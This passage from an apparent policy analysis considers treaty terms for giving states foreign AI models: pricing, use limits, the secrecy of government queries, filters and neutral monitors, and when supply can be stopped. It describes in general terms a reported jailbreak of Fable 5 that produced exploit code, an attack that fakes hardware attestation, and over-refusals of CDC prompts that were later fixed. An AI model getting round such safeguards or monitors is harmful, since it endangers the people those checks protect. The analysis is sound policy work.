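The running cost determines who bears the missing $18 million. If it is $1 per million tokens, the company still makes $1 million a month and gives up only profit, which it might never have earned if the state couldn't afford the full price. If it is $8, the company loses $6 million a month, which its other customers might cover through higher prices, its shareholders through lower profits, or the supplying state's taxpayers through a subsidy.

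Outsiders can't easily tell which case applies. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent about five weeks after announcing the model. Without the cut, Woolf notes, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost. The first price may have included a large margin, or the second may have been close to or below cost. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited more efficient inference and caching when it introduced those models at half their predecessors' prices or less.

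### How a discount becomes worthless

A dollar price written into a treaty would soon be out of date. According to Stanford figures that Libnanews cites, the price of GPT-3.5-level performance on one test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. If a treaty had fixed the price at 90 per cent below the November 2022 level, recipients would still have been paying $2 in October 2024, nearly 29 times the market price.

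Similarly, a percentage discount on a named model can leave a state paying more than the market price of a comparable newer one. GPT-6 Astra cost $50 per million output tokens in September. By November, OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol was within half a point of it on a coding test at about a fifth of the cost, according to company figures in Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*. A state entitled to Astra at half price would have paid $25 per million tokens when anyone could buy Sol for $10. A longer capability lag makes this more likely.

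Prices for the best models fall more slowly. GPT-6.2 Astra is only 20 per cent cheaper than its September predecessor, so a discount on the newest model would keep its value longer.

Prices can also rise. DeepSeek announced a "permanent" 75 per cent discount in May 2026 and a peak-hour surcharge in June (Jiang, *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*, 2026). In August it raised V4 Pro's output price from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak hours, saying it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably" (NDTV Profit, *DeepSeek Increases Prices For AI Services By Multiple Times*, 2026). DeepSeek still reserves the right in its price list to change prices, and a government that budgets once a year would need a stronger commitment.

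### Five ways to write the price

A most-favoured-customer clause would give the recipient state the lowest price that any customer pays. That price would adjust to the market without renegotiation, but Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case, so only an auditor could identify the lowest one. The company would also be reluctant to offer other customers discounts, because it would have to give every recipient state the same price, much as external reference pricing discourages low drug prices. The lowest commercial price might still be too high for a poor state.

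Charging cost plus a margin comes closest to Article V of the nuclear treaty, which excludes research and development from the charge. With a 10 per cent margin, the trillion tokens would cost $1.1 million a month if the running cost were $1 per million tokens, and $8.8 million if it were $8. Because the margin grows with the running cost, the company would have a strong incentive to report high costs and would earn more by being less efficient. An auditor would have to decide how much of a chip's purchase price to count when the same chip also trains models.

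Income tiers are easier to administer because the World Bank already publishes income figures. They work best for setting the size of each state's discount, with a minimum discount for every state that agrees not to build its own frontier models, however rich it is.

A free quota would leave the parties no price to dispute. If each of the five million users received 20,000 free output tokens a month, the state would get 100 billion tokens a month, worth $2 million at Opus 5.5's list price. The parties could define the quota as part of the reserved computing capacity, so that a price rise wouldn't shrink it. But the supplier would always lose money on the quota, so the supplying state would probably have to pay for it.

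A licence to a national host resembles Gilead's licences to generic manufacturers, but Gilead's six licensees will compete with one another, while a single national host would have a monopoly. The host would also need chips, which might sit idle for much of the day in a small state. OpenAI already charges 10 per cent more for processing data in a chosen region, which suggests that local hosting may not be cheaper.

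All five need protection against resale, which is easier with AI than with pills because a reseller needs only a server that forwards foreign customers' queries. A state that bought a trillion tokens a month at $2 per million and resold them at $15 would make $13 million a month. A monthly cap limits the supplier's loss and leaves the state's own ministries with fewer tokens if it resells any. The supplier could also restrict the discount to named public bodies and charge local companies the normal price. That would reduce the benefit to the economy, but it would avoid arguments over whether a local translation company with foreign customers was reselling the model.

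The most workable price term would probably combine several of these ideas. The recipient would pay a fixed percentage of the lowest public price, on the day of use, for any vetted model at least as capable as the one supplied. Poorer states would pay a smaller percentage and receive a free quota. If the recipient's price fell below the audited running cost, the supplying state would pay the company the difference. In the earlier example, a state entitled to GPT-6 Astra at half price would then have paid at most $5 per million output tokens instead of $25, if the parties accepted that GPT-6.2 Sol was at least as capable.

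## Limits on use, and the secrecy of a state's queries

A discount for named public bodies already restricts who may use a shared model. Suppliers will also want to restrict what those bodies do with it, because a defence ministry could use the same model to translate a manual or to plan an attack. To enforce these limits, a supplier has to know something about what the recipient asks the model. But a government has good reasons to hide its questions from a foreign company and from the state with authority over that company.

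### What a clause could forbid

A clause could forbid states from using the models to work on weapons, attack other states, repress their own people or train rival models. Forethought's draft includes commitments on sovereignty and persecution, but they would limit use only if the states receiving access made them, and the draft is unclear on whether they do.

A ban on all military use would stop an army from using the model for its payroll. A ban that covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is easier for states to accept, but vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions as weapons designers. Cyber agencies write working attacks to test their own networks, so a rule against attacks should depend on whether the target's owner has agreed to them. Repression is the hardest use to define, because governments that persecute people usually do so under their own laws.

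Nuclear exporters have set conditions like these since the 1950s. Under Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, a country that wants major American nuclear supplies must guarantee that it won't use them for any nuclear explosive device, for research on one, or for any other military purpose. It also needs American consent to pass the supplies to anyone else, or to enrich or reprocess the material.

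India's 1974 nuclear test shows why the exact wording of a use limit matters. India used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". In 1978 the United States added a ban on "any nuclear explosive device" to Section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act, so that a buyer's stated purpose no longer mattered. An access clause could restrict repression in the same way, by listing forbidden acts instead of motives. For example, it could forbid a state to use the model to compile lists of people who attended a demonstration, whatever reason the interior ministry gives.

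The American conditions also cover material made with the supplies, such as plutonium from a supplied reactor. It would make more sense for an access clause to cover only outputs that carry some of the model's abilities, such as another model trained on its answers or a working cyberattack. If the clause copied the American rule literally, it would cover every letter a tax office drafted with the model. The rule on passing supplies to others translates more simply, into a ban on lending an account to another government.

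### Four ways to enforce a limit

| Method | Who has to read the queries | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Nobody | Any breach that the recipient keeps quiet about |
| The model's own refusals | Nobody besides the model | Requests that hide their purpose |
| Automatic filters | Software | Requests that look harmless one at a time |
| Review of logs | Software, then people | Little, if the reviewers have time |

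Suppliers usually combine these methods. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude: Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, separate safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and customers accept a usage policy.

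Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so they work even where the supplier can't see a state's queries. But they also block some legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. A foreign health ministry would need the same help, and a treaty clause could set a deadline for the supplier to provide it.

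The company also decides what the model refuses. *Treaty-Following AI* explores agents that would follow a user's instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. Two governments could then agree on the rules for refusals instead of relying on a company's policy. The model would still have to determine what counts as persecution, using only the information the user gave it. A security service could, for example, ask it to match names with addresses and claim the work was for a census.

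Someone also has to decide how to translate the text into training for the model. Forethought's draft treats constraints on the "model spec", the document that sets out how the AI should behave, as a major decision. One suggested constraint would prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country. That would reassure recipients, but they would have few or no votes on it.

Filters are easier to change than trained refusals, and a supplying state can use this to pressure a company. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that Anthropic got the export controls of June 2026 lifted mainly by easing officials' worries that users could get round the model's guardrails. Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Foreign customers had no part in these talks. An access clause should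 therefore require a supplier to give notice before tightening a filter in a field the recipient relies on, except in an emergency.

People who review query logs can notice patterns that a filter misses, such as a hundred individually harmless questions that together describe a chemical plant. But this requires storing the queries, and the recipient state has to trust whoever reads them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

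In 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) refused to accept an American company's limits on the use of its models. The department had used the company's Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. The usage policy already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

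In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and engage targets without a human. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons. He also pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble these records into a picture of any person's life.

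The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, DW reported. But if buying records in bulk is legal, the Pentagon could still do under "all lawful uses" what Amodei considered mass surveillance. An Anthropic spokesperson said late compromise wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

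A limit to "lawful" use would be even weaker in a treaty, because the recipient state can change its own laws to allow what it wants to do. The treaty itself has to define the forbidden acts.

The other disagreement was over who decides on exceptions. According to a declaration by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the department would have to call it in real time for an exception to either limit. Anthropic insisted in March that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that operational decisions belonged to the military. Michael's account comes from one side of a lawsuit, but a general would understandably not want to have to phone a company for permission, and a foreign defence minister would want to even less. A treaty clause could let a standing panel rule on exceptions in advance.

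Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military can't plan properly if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The argument is stronger for a restraining state than for the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors, whereas a restraining state has promised not to build a replacement and may have only one supplier.

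On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August the California district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, although the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation.

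The courts applied different statutes. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court didn't dispute that the first law requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The court read the second law as requiring only a reasonable fear that the product might fail. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malice. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

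The appeals court's reasoning affects any supplier that builds limits into a model. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition of a risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. But the court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On that view, the customer sees a safety refusal as a possible failure. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that the ruling could discourage developers from adding safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

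The American government objected to limits far narrower than those it would probably want to put on foreign users. A state that agrees not to build its own models could reasonably ask why it should accept terms that its supplier's own military rejected. One answer is that the clause does not cover military use, and that civilian bodies in both countries face the same limits.

The California court found that the limits on Claude Gov were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its policy. A monitor recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. The Pentagon thus had the secrecy that a state would want if it agreed not to build its own models, and Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon's account of how it used the model.

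### What a ministry's queries reveal

A state's queries to a model can reveal its secrets. A finance ministry might ask a model to compare dates for a devaluation weeks before announcing it. Trade negotiators might ask for a fallback position, and a cyber agency might paste in a power company's code that contains an unfixed flaw. Even someone who can't read the queries can learn from their number. A sudden rise in queries from a defence ministry at night suggests that something is happening.

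States have spied on weaker partners for information about negotiations and legal disputes. In 2004 Australian agents reportedly bugged Timor-Leste's government offices while the two countries negotiated over oil and gas under the sea between them. Nearly a decade later, Australian officers seized documents from a lawyer who was advising Timor-Leste on the resulting dispute. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Australia to seal the documents and to stop interfering with the country's communications with its lawyers. If Timor-Leste had used an AI model for this work, the supplier hosting it could have read the same kind of information in the queries, without bugging offices or seizing documents.

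The company that runs the model could read a state's queries, and so could any cloud provider it rents machines from. The company's employees may look at queries to investigate misuse or fix a fault.

The supplying state's government may also be able to see a state's queries. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the provider stores it abroad. The order goes to the company, and a judge can forbid the company to tell the customer. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is broader. As Congress renewed it in 2024, it allowed the government to collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a separate warrant for each person. A leaked Section 702 certification from 2010 covered 193 countries. Switching to a Chinese supplier wouldn't remove the problem, because China's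 National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese organisations to support and assist the state's intelligence work.

Intruders are the third group. A supplier that serves thirty governments stores their queries in a few data centres, which makes it a better target than any one ministry.

### Technical and contractual protections

The table shows who could still read a query under each arrangement, assuming that it works as designed.

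| Arrangement | The company | The supplying state, through a legal order | An intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Yes, including stored copies | Yes | Yes |
| No-retention terms | While the query runs | New queries, if a court can order recording | While the query runs |
| Supplier's cloud in the recipient's region | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud that a local firm owns and runs | Not normally | Not directly | Yes |
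| Copy that the recipient hosts itself | No | No | If it defeats the recipient's own security |
| Confidential computing | No | Only with a hardware flaw or the chip maker's help | Only with a hardware flaw |
| Computing on encrypted data | No | No | No |

#### No-retention terms

Under a no-retention contract, the company deletes each query as soon as it answers. This costs almost nothing and protects against thieves and officials who come later, because there is no archive to take. In May 2025, the court handling The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order didn't cover API customers with zero-retention terms.

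The ministry can't check that the company deletes the text, and the company still handles it in readable form while the model processes it. Such contracts may also contain exceptions for legal duties or suspected abuse. A treaty would have to remove these exceptions or define them narrowly, since the company would otherwise decide what looks suspicious.

#### Regional and sovereign clouds

A regional cloud keeps data in a chosen place, which can satisfy a local data protection law and put the machines under the protection of the local police. The price may be modest, such as OpenAI's 10 per cent surcharge for processing in a chosen region. But the CLOUD Act applies to data that an American company controls, wherever it is stored, so a regional data centre under such a company's control offers little protection from an American order. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate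 inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that data hosted in France would never go to American authorities without French consent.

"Sovereign cloud" covers several arrangements with different legal effects. An American company may set up a European subsidiary with European staff, but the parent still owns it and may have to obey an American order to hand over data. A local company can instead own the data centre and license the software, as the French firms Bleu and S3NS do with Microsoft's and Google's technology. An American court would find it much harder to reach data held this way. The local company still installs updates from the American vendor, so its own engineers have to check them for anything that sends data out.

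#### Hosting by the recipient

A state that runs the model on its own machines can keep its queries inside its own network. The Pentagon's use of Claude Gov came close to this, although contractors and cloud companies ran much of the infrastructure. The California court noted that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and that the cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before use.

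Local hosting requires the recipient to provide chips, electricity and security staff, and it increases the supplier's risk of losing control of the weights. The recipient also has to know how to protect its own network. A small country's data centre might be easier for a foreign intelligence service to break into than Amazon's, in which case local hosting would hide the queries from the supplier but make them easier for other states to steal.

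#### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects a query on a machine that somebody else owns. The processor sets aside a sealed area of memory that the machine's administrator can't read. Before sending anything, the ministry's software requests proof of what the area contains, a check called remote attestation. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key that the chip maker built in. The ministry checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version its experts have inspected. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the ministry sends the encrypted query. The software in the sealed area decrypts the query, answers it and encrypts the answer.

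The loss of speed is now small. Researchers at ETH Zurich reported in 2025 that running language models in this mode on Nvidia's H100 chips reduced throughput by 4 to 8 per cent, and by less when the chips handled larger batches. For a state with a quota of 10,000 such chips, that is equivalent to losing 400 to 800 of them. A frontier model spread over many chips might lose more speed, because the links between the chips need protection too.

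The security is less settled. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University described an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing under $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extract the keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation. With such a key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine, including one with Nvidia's chips, look protected. The attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out most hackers but not the company that owns the data centre or anyone it lets in.

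Another weakness is that the chip makers Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a ministry that fears the US government would be relying on signatures from companies that government could pressure. The fingerprint also helps only if the ministry's experts can read the software behind it, which a supplier may consider almost as secret as the weights.

Encryption also leaves the size and timing of messages visible. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that an eavesdropper could often tell from the pattern of data packets whether an encrypted conversation with a chatbot concerned a chosen topic. Suppliers can obscure the pattern by adding random padding, which uses slightly more bandwidth.

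#### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the hardware. The ministry encrypts its query and keeps the key. The supplier's computer does arithmetic on the encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and only the ministry can read the result.

The method is still far too slow for frontier models. A system called THOR, published in 2025, took about ten minutes on one graphics chip to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters. At that speed, a tax office with ten million short letters to sort would need 10,000 such chips for a week. BERT-base can only classify text, and the largest open-weight models have around 10,000 times as many parameters. A ministry might accept the time and computing power needed for one very sensitive lookup, but an access clause can't rely on this method for now.

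### Inviolable data

Diplomatic law offers another kind of protection. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes an embassy's archives and documents inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be", so the host state may not search or seize them, even outside the embassy building.

Estonia extended this idea to computers. After a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, it wanted copies of its essential government databases abroad, so that the state could keep working if it lost control of its territory. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg for a "data embassy" in a Luxembourg government data centre. The site isn't part of an ordinary embassy, so the agreement itself makes the premises inviolable, and Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's permission to enter.

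An access clause could declare that a recipient state's queries, the answers and any fine-tuning data are inviolable archives wherever they are stored. The supplying state would also have to change its own law. Otherwise a judge could still order the company to hand over the data under the CLOUD Act, and the company would have to choose between obeying the order and complying with the treaty. The company would also need permission to tell the recipient state about any improper order.

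Estonia's arrangement with Luxembourg was easier to agree on than this one would be. Luxembourg gives up little by staying out of the room where Estonia's land registers are stored, and Estonia chose a small ally with no obvious wish to read them. A state supplying AI would be promising not to read queries that constantly pass through its own companies' machines, and its intelligence services could break that promise without anyone noticing. Legal protection therefore works best together with confidential computing. The protected servers could be in a third state that neither supplies the model nor competes with the recipient.

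### Checking compliance without reading everything

A recipient with all these protections could ask a shared model to plan repression without anyone else knowing. Few suppliers would offer such access in exchange for a promise not to train frontier models. But if the supplier reads every query, the recipient gives a foreign state a continuous record of its government's work.

The conflict is smaller for some prohibitions than for others. A supplier doesn't need to read queries to check whether a state is training a rival model on its own chips. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late reply suggests that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Cyberattacks leave traces on the victim's machines, although it can take months to establish who was responsible.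 Work on weapons and repression may leave no evidence outside the queries, so these two uses are the main reason a supplier would need to read them.

#### Filters in the protected hardware

The supplier's filter could run inside the sealed memory area, next to the model. It would read every query and send nothing out unless it found a violation. Attestation would let the recipient confirm that the filter did only this, and let the supplier confirm that nobody had removed it. The monitor on Claude Gov already provides some of this privacy, since it scores prompts without showing Anthropic the results.

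Arms control experts have built similar devices. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the warhead's design. The detector sat behind an "information barrier" and showed only a green or a red light. Each side had to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the equipment, which was as hard as making the measurement.

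A query filter could also flag far more harmless queries than violations, because violations are rare and filters make mistakes. Suppose a state's ministries send 10 million queries a month, of which 10 break the rules. A filter that catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags one harmless query in 1,000 would report 9 violations and about 10,000 harmless queries. A disproportionate share of the harmless ones would come from the virus laboratory and the cyber agency, whose work most resembles a violation. The filter would therefore expose some of the state's most sensitive work, even if the state had been promised that only violations would be revealed.

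A second filter that wrongly flagged one in 100 of those queries would cut the reports of innocent queries to about 100, if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. The mistakes would probably be correlated, since both filters would flag the same virus research.

A safer design would have the filter block a query and report only a monthly count of blocked queries. Because a user could reword a blocked query and try again, the filter would also need to suspend an account after repeated attempts. The supplier could not investigate individual cases, but it would learn if the count rose sharply and could ask for an explanation.

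#### A neutral monitor

Someone still has to review the disputed cases. The supplier and the recipient could jointly appoint a monitor, perhaps from the treaty's agency. The monitor's staff would read flagged queries in a secure room in the recipient's territory and report only whether a breach had occurred and under which rule. If a reviewer needed ten minutes per query, the 10,000 flags in the example would take about 1,700 hours a month, which is full-time work for ten or eleven people. With counts and second filters, one or two reviewers would be enough.

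The recipient would also have to trust the reviewers who read its queries, and the history of international inspection gives it some reason to hesitate. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had worked undercover in the United Nations teams that searched Iraq for banned weapons. A clause could reduce this danger by excluding citizens of the supplying state and letting the recipient reject individual reviewers. The supplier would want a similar right to reject reviewers friendly to the recipient.

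#### Separate arrangements for sensitive ministries

A treaty could also avoid much of the conflict by setting different rules for different ministries. Schools, tax offices and hospitals send most of the queries and have the least to hide from a foreign intelligence service, although their records about citizens still need protection. They could use the newest vetted model with automatic filters, under terms that forbid retaining their queries.

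Foreign and finance ministries need secrecy more than they need the newest model. The best open-weight models are only four to seven months or so behind the frontier, and a state can run one on its own machines without telling anybody. A supplier therefore gives up little by offering these ministries an unmonitored hosted model that is no more capable than the best open-weight one. It would also gain little by reading their queries, because any official who wanted to hide something would use the open-weight model. This reasoning would fail if the treaty also banned the publication of new weights.

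The cyber defence agency is the hardest case, because it needs the newest model and its queries describe weaknesses in its own country's networks. It is also the agency whose misuse of the model the supplier has most reason to fear. A filter in protected hardware, with a neutral monitor to review flagged queries, suits this agency better than either full secrecy or full review, and the agency has few enough users to make careful review practical. The agency could also run an open-weight model at home for queries that detail its worst unpatched flaws, and use the supplier's model for the rest.

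## When supply can be stopped

Even a cyber agency with private queries and a monitor it trusts loses access to its model if the supplier's government orders the supplier to stop providing it. That happened in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Nineteen days in June

At 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring foreign nationals from using two of its models without a US licence. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The order took effect at once and the company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so that night it switched off both models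 for everyone and left its other models running.

The letter cited a general fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official was more specific in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that another company had claimed to jailbreak Mythos and that the administration had asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own defences. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards so that it found several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

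Anthropic considered this harmless and reported that every other model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The company had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

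Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is also part of Commerce. According to Anthropic, researchers there agreed that the company's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after it improved them. These accounts are hard to reconcile, although officials could think the safeguards strong and still fear what would happen if they failed.

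Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff to use Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it to a set of American institutions. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 began to come back the next day. Customers got back a slightly worse product, because Anthropic had added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also diverts a larger number of harmless coding requests to the older Opus 4.8.

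Foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 at that point, even though a licence was no longer needed. Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the government to extend access to them. A clause that only required the supplying state to lift its restrictions would have left those partners without the model.

### What users lost and how allies reacted

The timing limited the damage, because nobody can build much on a model in three days. Customers could also switch to Opus 4.8, which trailed Fable 5 by about four months of progress on Epoch AI's index.

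Some still described the loss as severe. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, sued the US government on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion was making a legal claim, however, and had used the model for three days at most. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) reports that Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5.

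The exposed users were probably fewer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies whose systems automatically adopt the newest model. Cyber defenders also had a real problem, because Opus 4.8 is a poor substitute for Mythos 5. The same order a year after launch would have hit ministries that had spent that year building on the models.

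Allied governments worried more about the precedent than about the outage. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) concluded that an American "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical. The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, objected to Washington treating Europe like everyone else. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner," he said (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*, 2026).

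At the G7 summit, leaders discussed an exemption for trusted partners. President Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials saw the dangers of frontier models, but described their response as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday. He warned that nobody would buy AI that might be shut off, and said France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was milder. She praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and said both sides gained if Europe used the best models, Japan Today reported.

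Several European politicians concluded that Europe should build its own models faster. States that accept an access clause agree not to build their own, so the clause would need much better rules for stopping supply than the ones the Commerce Department applied in June.

### The power that Commerce kept

When Lutnick restored access, he kept most of his power to withdraw it. In the letter of 26 June he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later, according to Sobhan, he wrote that Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments, which include reporting malicious activity to the US government. A foreign ministry could therefore lose access to a model because its developer broke a commitment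 to the US government.

Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. He also explained that letters like the one in June don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. So one department can cut off an ally without the consent of the State Department, which manages the alliance.

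It is doubtful that Commerce had this power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The other is a regulation against diversion to military intelligence users, but it covers only certain countries, including China and Russia, while the order applied worldwide. The department had also issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have it.

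On 18 June, four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been free to fix the problem first, what would persuade him to restore access and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Their questions are a good checklist for a treaty, which could answer all of them before anyone stops supply.

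### Why a ban on stopping supply would be dangerous

A supplier should be able to stop supply in an emergency, even though a restraining state might ask for a promise that it never will. Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft treaty treats the withdrawal of API access as an emergency safety measure. Suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak for a model that can plan attacks on power grids. A supplier that had to keep serving thirty governments could not shut off the model, and attackers would need access to only one of those governments' accounts to exploit it.

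The supplier therefore has to be able to stop supply before arguing its case. The treaty can still limit the reasons for a stop and how long it lasts, and specify what the recipient uses in the meantime. These rules should depend on the reason, because a secret training run, a jailbreak, a fear of spies and a bankrupt company require different evidence and notice.

### Breach by the recipient

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows parties to suspend or end a treaty, in whole or in part, if another party commits a material breach. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. Secretly training a frontier model would clearly qualify, but an official lending a login to a colleague abroad would not.

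The supplier also has to wait until the breach has happened. In May 1992, Hungary announced that it was ending a treaty with Czechoslovakia about dams on the Danube, while Czechoslovakia was preparing to divert the river on its own. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had acted too early, because Czechoslovakia did not violate the treaty until it diverted the water that October. By the same reasoning, a supplier that sees a restraining state buying chips and hiring engineers has grounds to ask for an inspection, but not yet to stop supply.

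Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a state that wants to suspend a treaty to notify the other parties, give its reasons and normally wait at least three months. The United States has never ratified the Convention, though it accepts much of the text as customary law, so drafters should put the procedure in the access clause. Under that clause, an expert committee that judges whether states are in good standing would first have to confirm the breach. Three months' notice would then give hospitals that use the model time to move to another system.

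Article 60 works less well for a recipient whose supplier breaks the treaty. If the treaty has many parties, a state specially affected by a breach may suspend it only between itself and the violator. This would not free the recipient to train its own frontier model, because doing so would still break its promise to the other parties. A broader rule lets a party suspend the treaty towards everyone when a breach radically changes every party's position, as a breach of a disarmament treaty might. Cutting off one small state would probably not meet that test, so the clause should explicitly give a recipient the right to suspend the treaty towards everyone if its supplier cuts it off in breach of the treaty.

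### A safety flaw

The developer will often be the first to learn of a flaw. Either the developer or its government should be able to stop supply of the model without notice, because a public warning would help attackers find the flaw. The evidence of the flaw should be a demonstration that independent testers can repeat.

After the June order, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily it can be discovered. If Anthropic's tests were sound, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first criterion. An independent panel would have to do the scoring, because a developer has a reason to underrate a flaw and a government looking for leverage has a reason to overrate it.

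A simple test of the supplier's good faith is whether it stops the model at home too. A jailbreak works equally well in any country, but the June order restricted only foreigners. Americans lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from Americans. A treaty recipient's ministries would have registered accounts, so the supplier could easily keep serving them while shutting out everyone else, or shut out only them. A rule of equal treatment would protect the ministries from being singled out, and domestic customers who also wanted the model back would be influential allies.

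### The supplier's national security

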